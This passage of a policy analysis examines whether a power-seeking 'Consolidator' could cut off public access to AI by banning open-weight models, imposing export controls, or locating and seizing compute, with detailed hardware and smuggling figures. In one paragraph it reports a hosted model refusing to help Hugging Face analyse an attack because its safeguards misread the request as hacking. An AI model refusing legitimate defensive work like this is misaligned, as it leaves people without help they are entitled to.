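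If one person secretly keeps a copy of an old model, erasure has failed because the model still exists. Denial of use has succeeded against everyone else, who can't use a file they don't know about, but it has succeeded against the owner only if she lacks a machine that can run the model. Loss of leverage has almost certainly happened too, because one person using an old model in secret is no check on a Consolidator. She may still benefit privately, such as by getting medical advice or help with her work, but she can't defend other people's access without revealing that she has the model.

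A copy on someone's drive can also be lost or become unusable. The drive may fail without warning, or the owner may die without telling anyone what is on it. She needs working software to load the file, and anyone she gives it to will want a hash or other evidence that it is the real model.

Suppose a thousand people each have a copy in a drawer, and none of them knows about the others. It is then extremely unlikely that every copy will be erased, but the rest of the public has no more access than before. To share the model, the holders would have to contact one another or upload the file, and the Consolidator could try to trace every message or upload, so their safest course is to wait. If the Consolidator later lost power or stopped looking, any one of them could post a torrent link, and the model could circulate widely again within days.

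## Outlawing models and stopping new releases

A Consolidator that cannot find every copy of a model can still make using one a crime. The law could ban publishing weights, hosting models for others, using them in business, or merely having them.

| What the law forbids | Who must obey | How a government would notice a breach | What use would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers, and anyone who uploads a copy | Looking at public websites and torrent links | Use of every copy already downloaded, and of new foreign releases |
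| Hosting models | Model-sharing websites, clouds, and firms that run models for customers | Reading their catalogues and sending test questions | Use on people's own machines and through foreign hosts |
| Business use | Companies, universities and public bodies | Audits, contract declarations, tips from employees | Personal use, and business use that nobody admits to |
| Private possession | Everyone | Searches of homes and devices, informers | Whatever stays hidden |

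Only a ban on possession covers model copies that people already keep on offline drives. To enforce it, police would have to search millions of homes and devices, unless they used AI surveillance to find the copies.

Business use is also harder to police than it looks, because a company can break the law without knowing it. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026), reports that developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A company may buy software without knowing that the supplier built it on one of these models under a new name. A government could require suppliers to declare which models they use. Some would lie, but a firm that lies risks being exposed by its auditors, insurers or disgruntled former employees.

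### The dispute over enforceability

The usual objection to a ban is that it comes too late, because people already have the files and can pass them on, and many of those people live in other countries. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right chokepoints.

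The reply is that a ban on hosting and business use would remove most use even if the files survived.

How people reach open models now provides some evidence for this. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to whichever host they choose. According to an essay in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. All of that use goes through a host, so a government could end it without searching homes if it banned hosting and stopped OpenRouter from passing requests to hosts abroad. However, OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and its figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

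Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most organisations that own such hardware have lawyers and would stop running the models if the law required it.

A government that fears misuse has to stop criminals, who are the least likely to obey a ban, so for that purpose the sceptics are largely right. A Consolidator has more to fear from companies, universities, newspapers and political parties that use AI openly and at scale, and they would have to comply or defy the ban in public. A ban on hosting and business use could therefore achieve the Consolidator's aims even if thousands of people kept using old models at home.

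Such a ban would work better if the Consolidator offered a substitute. Few companies would risk prosecution to keep an open model if they could rent a better one cheaply and legally. They would then depend on an account that the Consolidator could close.

However, a domestic law does not bind rival states. China could keep running Kimi K3 in its own data centres whatever the US Congress decided.

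### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE Group, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The US government had let Fable 5 return less than four weeks before K3's weights came out. K3's release reopened a debate in Washington about whether to restrict open-weight models as the government already restricted advanced chips.

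Earlier American policy deliberately exempted open models. On January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A developer could therefore publish weights without the licence it would have needed to send them to one foreign customer. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies were due to start complying.

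An export rule would have done little about Kimi K3 anyway, because the model was coming into the United States. The proposals of 2026 tried other routes:

- Some would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. A listing could cost Moonshot American chips, software and cloud services. It would not by itself make it illegal for an American to download Kimi K3, though cautious company lawyers might advise against it.
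- Others would make hosts liable for the models they carry. A host that cannot estimate what it might owe in damages may drop a model without any official banning it, much as Civitai removed models under pressure from payment processors.
- Draft bills would require developers to get a licence before releasing certain models. This could stop an American release, but Moonshot is outside the reach of an American licensing office.

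The technology industry opposed broad restrictions in its open letter of August 2026. Microsoft and the other signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation to build on. They argued that the country's leadership depends more on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector than on any one frontier model. Some signatories sell the cloud services on which customers run open models, so they also have a financial stake in opposing restrictions.

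The Lawfare essay is more ambivalent about controls. It accepts that they could be justifiable for a model with strong offensive cyber abilities, but it cites the chip controls on China as a cautionary example. It argues that three years of tightening them gave Washington no durable lead and may have helped Chinese developers catch up. That last claim is hard to test, since nobody knows how far those developers would have got with all the chips they wanted.

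Free speech is the main constitutional objection to restricting open models in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning fits weights less well, because researchers study and exchange them but nobody reads the numbers to learn what their author thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could well treat weights the same way.

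The objection is probably strongest against a ban on publishing and weakest against rules on which models government contractors may use. It also holds only if the government obeys its courts, which a Consolidator might not do.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing has much more direct power over the supply of strong open models, because so many of their developers are Chinese. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (*Announcement No. 48*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would be barred from exporting prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones.

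For large models, the controls would cover weights, source code and other core parts. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would apply to models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on tests of things such as performance and safety. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold. *What Is the “Chinese AI Ban” About?*, an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, also mentions a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A model trained on what the state classes as "core data" could not leave the country whatever its size, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence.

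How the draft treats a restricted model depends on the way it reaches foreigners. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson set out the main cases in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026):

- Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, stays outside the controls.
- A new open release gets an automatic licence or similar easy treatment, so that the company can export almost as soon as it files.
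- Foreigners can keep using the model through an app, a website or an API without any export licence, and small versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the controls.
- Installing the model on servers abroad counts as an export. The licence can be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud.

Stan describes open-source technology as exempt. This is right for models that developers have already published, but a new release of a restricted model would need a licence. The difference is small while licences are automatic. If officials later decided to examine each application, the forms, the thresholds and every company's legal duty to apply would already be in place. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, similarly argues that Beijing is making clear that it can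 shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so.

A temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the rule covers their technology and, if it does, report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value before exporting. This requirement is awkward to apply to an open release because anyone with an internet connection can be a recipient.

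Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by October 22, according to Yuyuan Tantian. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, Cailian Press reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration for Taking AI Models Overseas* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, made the weights of its GLM-5.3 public after the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ministries took public comments on the draft until November 15.

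The rules could even encourage some releases, because a clear procedure removes some of the doubt about what is legal. The founder of a Chinese AI start-up told Cailian Press that small companies used to guess where the legal limits lay and held back their foreign business to be safe.

There are also reasons to expect tighter control. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, CNAS wrote that the draft controls were a sign that Beijing might be shifting from its long support for open weights.

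Webster, writing two months before the draft, thought that Beijing could already stop its companies from publishing models, by legal or other means, but had not seen a risk that justified doing so. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change this, because the state already watches the platforms they would need to reach people. He thought cyber threats to Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger. The draft fits his guess fairly well, since it would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities.

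Beijing could also delay releases without ending them. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Officials could hold back a leading model and let the company publish it a year later, once better models had pushed it out of the top ten. Foreign users would still get open models, but not the most advanced ones. The ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would let Beijing reward friendly countries with earlier access.

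### Whether a few governments could end the supply

Few enough organisations produce strong open models that governments could stop most new releases. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training one in 2026 costs around $200 million, and a developer that gives the model away cannot recover that money by charging for downloads. Few organisations can afford this, and governments know where to find them. Chinese developers lead in open models, but OpenAI and France's Mistral have also published weights, so *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, simplifies a little when it describes a market split between closed American models and open Chinese ones. If the Chinese, American and French governments gave orders to perhaps twenty companies, they could stop nearly all new open models near the frontier, but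 this would not remove existing copies.

Beijing and Washington would not need a joint plan. Beijing might act for fear of cyberattacks, and Washington for fear of China. Even without a ban, companies might stop releasing open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains China's openness partly by its shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute. A company that lacks the chips to serve the world can still win users by letting them run its model on their own hardware. If Chinese companies get more chips, they may prefer to charge for access. State support has also helped open releases, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that it is not guaranteed to continue.

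Such a shutdown would be hard to sustain between rivals. While other states keep their models closed, any state that publishes a good one can win users worldwide, which is roughly what China has been doing. Each government would have to trust the others not to publish. A Consolidator that had already subdued its main rival would have far less of this problem, since it would mainly have to worry about smaller states.

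Some of these states could pay for a model, since $200 million is well within a mid-sized government's budget, but far fewer have the experience to build one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights someone else published, and without new releases they would have to keep building on old ones. The other 17 are the most likely to continue if they can get the chips, though a government that pays for a national model doesn't have to publish the weights.

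Leaks are harder to legislate against. LLaMA leaked even though Meta never meant to publish it, and anyone who steals a model's weights is already breaking the law. A Consolidator would have to guard its own best model for as long as it wanted to keep others behind, because one theft could give them a model at the frontier.

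## How much hardware a saved model needs

Someone who has saved or stolen a model still needs a machine to run it on. How much fast memory the machine has determines whether the model fits, and how quickly its chips can read that memory largely determines how fast the model generates text.

### Memory for the weights

The memory a model needs is its number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, the precision that Moonshot trained most of them for. A top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of these cards to hold the weights.

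The published file is somewhat larger because it stores some parts of the model at higher precision. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, which would take 49 cards. The research group Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in 2025, so the cards alone would cost about $120,000. At full load they would draw about 28 kilowatts, more than many homes' electricity supply can deliver.

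### Memory bandwidth and mixture-of-experts models

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory every weight they use. Dividing the memory's bandwidth (how much it can deliver per second) by the amount read per token gives the maximum speed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) calculates this limit for a 70-billion-parameter model on a top-end MacBook. Even with the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the laptop must read about 40 gigabytes per token, which limits it to 8 to 12 tokens a second.

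Models divided into experts, like K3, are called mixture-of-experts models, and they are much faster for their size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, so the same laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens a second, although the laptop still has to hold all 117 billion.

K3 uses 104 billion of its weights per token, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits per weight, a machine has to read 52 gigabytes for each token. The table shows the resulting maximum speeds for machines an enthusiast might own. The last column gives the time needed to write 120,000 tokens, K3's average output per task in a test of long office assignments by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models.

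| Where the weights are | Read speed, gigabytes per second | Most tokens per second | Time for 120,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast solid-state drive | 7 | 0.13 | 10 days |
| Ordinary memory in an old two-processor server | 410 | 8 | 4 hours |
| Four linked Mac Studios | 819 | 16 | 2 hours |
| 49 linked gaming cards | 1,790 | 34 | 1 hour |

The table assumes that linked machines run one after another, each handling a few of the model's layers. Linking them this way adds memory but doesn't make the model generate text faster for a single user.

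Real speeds are lower. In November 2025 the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Willison reports that it wrote about 15 tokens a second, which is roughly 30% of its ceiling. At the same efficiency, four of these computers would run K3 at about 5 tokens a second and take seven hours to finish the office assignment.

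The server in the table comes from a forum post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, which proposes using second-hand AMD machines with ordinary memory instead of spending tens of thousands of dollars on graphics cards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 has to run on sophisticated AI chips in the cloud. That is true for anyone who wants to serve customers, but a patient enthusiast with money to spend could probably run it without those chips.

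### Many users and long tasks

The software that most K3 hosts would use is built for data-centre chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. Either set has about 2.3 terabytes of memory. Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, which even a small business could afford for an afternoon if a cloud company accepted it as a customer. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the experts further, to 2.5 bits per weight, but still requires eight H200s, which are also data-centre chips.

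Besides the weights, a host has to store working data on every token in a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Umans, a company that hosts Kimi K3, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it sets aside about 3 terabytes of ordinary memory for agent sessions that have paused between steps. That memory holds the working data for 24.8 million tokens, at about 120 kilobytes each. A single session at K3's limit of a million tokens would therefore need about 120 gigabytes, nearly as much memory as four gaming cards have.

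Data centres offset these costs by serving many people at once, which lets the chips read a weight once and use it for several users. In a test by OpenZeka, a hardware vendor, one machine with eight B300s handled 64 requests at the same time and wrote about 1,800 tokens a second in total. At that rate it would finish up to 1,300 of the office assignments a day, compared with three or four for the four Mac Studios, although the test used very short requests and long ones would run slower.

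The mixture-of-experts design saves less reading when many people share a machine, because their tokens use different experts. If 64 tokens each picked 16 of K3's 896 experts at random, together they would use about two-thirds of the experts.

### A model that fits on one card

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, is small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. The first row of scores below comes from the July and August version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The second row comes from a harder version that Artificial Analysis introduced later.

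| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 27 billion |
| Weights used per token | 104 billion | 27 billion |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 32 GB cards needed | 44 | 1 |
| Index, July–August 2026, highest effort | 57 | 52 |
| Newer index, low effort | 17 | 16 |

K3 has about a hundred times as many weights as Qwen 3.8 27B but scored only five points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) published K3's score of 57 in July. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the smaller model "truly astonishing". The company slightly revised the index between the two tests, so the gap is approximate.

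The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* and *Qwen3.8 27B*. They are weaker evidence because "low effort" may mean different things for the two models. At its highest effort, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on the newer index.

Moonshot has also replaced K3. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). That model had scored 55 on the version of the index in use in October, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

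The overall score probably overstates what small models can do, because they know fewer facts. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found that an earlier model of the same size, Qwen3.5 27B, matched the overall score of GPT-5 at medium effort, but scored −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The company says extra reasoning can't close this gap. Letting the model search a saved encyclopedia might close some of it.

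Qwen3.8 27B is also slow. It takes nearly 29 minutes per index task on a hosted service, about twice the median for comparable models, because it writes so much before it answers.

### The consumer lag and progress at fixed size

Epoch AI found that models that run on a single top gaming graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, based on four measures of ability and data up to August 2025. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size have trailed the frontier by four months on average since January 2026.

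The newer results fit the 2025 estimate reasonably well. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a model that fits on one card had matched its medium setting by April 2026. GPT-5 had a better setting, so the lag behind the frontier of the time was probably longer than eight months.

Small models have also improved very quickly without getting bigger. Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on the August version of the index, up from 38 for Qwen3.6 27B, released four months earlier, according to the cloud vendor Qubrid. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that would run on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026 its score rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. This is a large improvement, but the article goes too far in calling it a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, since a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence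 of a score of 20.

Stopping new releases would not end all of this improvement, because people could still use better compression on the models they already have. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the top model in the MacBook comparison, has 284 billion parameters and did not fit on the laptop as released. It fit after a programmer known as antirez compressed it to 81 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. There must be a limit, though, to how far a model can shrink before it stops being useful.

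### Pooling scattered machines

People who can't afford one large machine might combine many small ones. Hobbyists already do this within a room. *The Hardware Stood Still* describes people linking several ordinary computers because the memory available in a single one has stopped growing. Hannun's pair of Mac Studios worked the same way.

Running a model split across the internet is much slower. Suppose 49 people each hold a slice of K3 on a gaming card. For each token, data has to pass through all 49 homes in turn. Each hop carries perhaps 14 kilobytes but might take 30 milliseconds, so a token would take about 1.5 seconds and the 120,000-token assignment would take about two days. Petals, a volunteer system from 2022, managed about one token a second with a 176-billion-parameter model, so this estimate is at least plausible.

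The group could serve many users at once, since the third home can process one person's token while the thirtieth processes another's. A small model could also speed up replies by predicting several tokens ahead for K3 to check in a single pass through the homes. But if one home dropped out, somebody would have to download its slice of the model again, which would take over 40 minutes on a 100-megabit connection.

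Training over the internet seems even harder. In ordinary training, the machines exchange an update for every weight after every step. For a 72-billion-parameter model, each update is about 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over the same connection, and a training run takes many thousands of steps.

Newer methods avoid most communication between participants by letting each one train alone for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents, cutting communication about 400-fold and keeping the chips busy at least 83% of the time. In 2025 it used scattered machines to further train a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had published. In 2026 participants in the Templar project trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, from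 scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

Slow connections now add surprisingly little time to training. Memory is a bigger obstacle for households, because in these methods each participant normally holds a complete copy of the model, plus other data that training requires. For a model with 72 billion parameters, this takes more than a terabyte of memory. INTELLECT-1's participants each contributed eight H100s, so the machines were data-centre hardware, though they were far apart.

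The other obstacle is the total computing required. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), or about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold mentioned in connection with China's draft export controls. Volunteers would need roughly 40,000 top gaming cards running constantly for a year to reach that threshold, even if they lost no time to communication.

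### What people could still do at home

A person with one good gaming card and a saved copy of Qwen3.8 27B could run a private assistant that writes, translates, summarises documents and helps with programming, at a comfortable speed and without an internet connection. It could also carry out longer tasks, one or two at a time, and the owner could retrain it for a special purpose with modest extra effort. This covers most of what people now use hosted models for, although the saved model's answers would contain more factual errors.

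An organisation with its own servers could run a much larger model. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an American hosted model refused to help analyse the attack because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per weight it would need about as much memory as 12 gaming cards provide, which many universities and mid-sized companies could afford.

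A model like K3 needs a data centre once more than a few people depend on it. So does running hundreds of agents at once, whether to defend a large network or to do research fast enough that it might worry a Consolidator. Training a new model near the frontier needs a very large data centre, or several. If the data centres were lost, millions of people would still have useful AI, but they would find it very hard to build anything better.

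## Finding and seizing the hardware

A Consolidator could go after the machines that run a model instead of the copies of the model. It would have to locate each machine, get someone with authority or force to it, and take it or switch it off before the holder reacts. It may be able to do one of these but not another. American officials can find a large data centre in Inner Mongolia on a satellite image, but they can't send police into it. Police can be sent to any house in Ohio, but officials don't know which houses contain a powerful graphics card.

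| | Locating it | Reaching it | Taking it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt data centre | Easy: satellite images and building permits reveal it | Easy at home, very hard in a hostile state | Easy: nobody can move a million chips overnight |
| Company server room | Moderate: the seller has invoices, and employees know about it | Easy at home: the company has an address | Moderate: staff could drive a server away in an afternoon |
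| Gaming computer | Hard: it looks like any other | Easy for one home, very hard for millions | Hard once the first raids make the news |

People would hear about a search for gaming cards on its first day, long before it was finished. If 100 million homes have a card and the Consolidator has 10,000 search teams that each visit ten homes a day, the search would take 1,000 days.

The owner of a gigawatt data centre can't keep the chips from being seized, but can send copies of the models elsewhere first. At 10 gigabits per second, copying the compressed version of Kimi K3 would take about 20 minutes.

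### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for controlling AI through its hardware, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a very concentrated supply chain. The paper is mainly about how governments could oversee the development of new models. A Consolidator also has to deal with chips that people already own, and the four properties hold less well for those.

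Large computing clusters are detectable because they need so much power and other resources. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts. The largest sites now draw about forty times that, so they are even easier to find than they were in 2024. But according to the paper, a single copy of a model can run on so little compute that it is extremely difficult to tell which computers are running it.

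Compute is excludable because a chip has limited capacity and its holder can deny others access. Two people can use the same file at once, but they can't both use a chip's full capacity at once. The holder may be a university or a rival government, so a Consolidator can gain control over access only by taking the chip or controlling its owner.

Chips are also easy to count, and their speed and memory are published. After a sale, somebody has to visit the building to count them, but inspectors can compare their count with the sales total, which they can't do for copies of a model. If a manufacturer has sold a million chips and inspectors have found 900,000, the Consolidator knows that roughly 100,000 are missing or broken.

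Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. This concentration matters a great deal for new chips but much less for chips that customers already have, unless the maker can disable them remotely. A search for those chips could still start with the maker's sales records.

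Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, partly to protect privacy, though a Consolidator would presumably ignore that advice.

### How much the largest sites hold

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its capacity was about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws slightly less power than the New Carlisle site but has more compute, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest sites by compute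 have a combined 4.4 million.

Stanford HAI (2026) estimates the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million. If the total was 20 million at the end of 2025 and has since grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate at which new sales are growing according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it would have reached about 40 million by autumn 2026. The five largest sites would then hold 11% of it.

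An estimate based on power also gives the five largest sites about 11% of the world's AI compute. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have a capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, and the five largest by power account for 3.9 of these. In September, when Epoch AI covered 86 sites, those sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. The 11% figure assumes that compute is proportional to power and that the 44% hasn't changed much.

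| What the Consolidator takes | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 alone | 3% |
| The five largest sites | 11% |
| All 86 sites that Epoch AI covered in September 2026 | 44% |
| Everything that five American companies own | 71% |
| Everything in the United States | 72% |

Taking only the largest sites would therefore leave most of the world's compute untouched. Even if the Consolidator took all 86 sites, about 22 million H100-equivalents would remain, slightly more than the world had at the end of 2025. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter also doubles about every nine months, so the seized share would soon shrink unless the Consolidator also controlled new production.

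An American Consolidator would do much better to start with the owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone has about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and mostly rent it from these companies. All five owners are American, so the US government could probably control their chips by order, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, without raiding data centres.

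The last two rows of the table overlap heavily, so they cannot be added together. They also cover different periods, as the 72% is a share of the compute installed since 2022. Some chips that American companies own are abroad, and some chips in the United States belong to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" customers, which excludes the biggest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese buyers. Most of the company server rooms in the first table fall into this group, and nobody has published a list of them.

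These totals also leave out gaming cards. If 100 million work and each does a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic, they add up to 5 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much raw computing power as the five largest data centres have, spread over 100 million places, though this rough estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Owners couldn't pool their cards to do the same work as those data centres, but many of these machines can run a useful small model on their own, as can recent MacBooks, whose chips are free of export restrictions, according to *Small models, big threats* (2026).

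### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have brought them in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is only about 3% of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's.

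The cases came to light in several ways:

- **A suspicious buyer.** The US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. According to the indictment, that company had no capacity to store or use what it was buying.
- **A stocktake.** Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went.
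- **A very large order.** A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million purchase, which was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff.
- **Customs records.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports.

Reporters easily found dozens of sellers in China, because selling the banned chips is legal there and the sellers need customers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes into the country. In one, universities and research institutions bought the chips directly.

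The evidence that most chip smuggling goes unnoticed is thin. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on its assumption that investigators and reporters detect about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS's (2025) estimate for 2024 is also very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. The known cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is already a serious problem for a Consolidator. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, but very large shipments clearly got through before anyone stopped them.

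Someone who keeps a machine is in some ways harder to catch than a smuggler. Smugglers have to order chips, ship them and find buyers, and most of the cases above began with one of those steps. A company that bought eight chips in 2025 and now keeps quiet about them does none of this, but it probably bought them under its own name, so the seller has a record. A buyer who paid cash for a second-hand server would be much harder to trace.

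The smugglers' great advantage was China's border, which kept American inspectors away from chips that had reached the country. A company hiding chips inside the Consolidator's territory would not have that protection, so the smuggling figures probably overstate how easy it would be to hide chips there.

Even if a seizure missed only a small share of the hardware, many people would still have access to AI. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so 660,000 H100-equivalents could support roughly 20,000 such installations. If the Consolidator found 99% of them, about 200 would remain, and each could serve dozens of people at once.

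### Power, heat and purchases

Large clusters are hard to hide even from outsiders. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images, and sometimes uses drones or thermal cameras. It can often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

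Public tracking has missed a lot of AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of AI supercomputers in early 2025, and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. A government could find much more, because it can demand electricity bills, customs declarations and sales records that researchers never see.

These records would be less useful for finding small installations. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 32 chips that ran Kimi K3 would draw about 40, and a small factory could use that much extra power without anyone noticing. Sastry and colleagues also warn that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

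For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips instead of trying to detect secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. This works well for chips that inspectors can follow from the factory, but for chips already sold they have to start with what owners declare, and an owner who wants to hide a server will leave it out.

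Employees may be more likely than satellites to expose a company's hidden server room. Anyone who installs, repairs or uses the machines could report them for a reward or out of fear, whereas a hobbyist can run a single machine without telling anyone.

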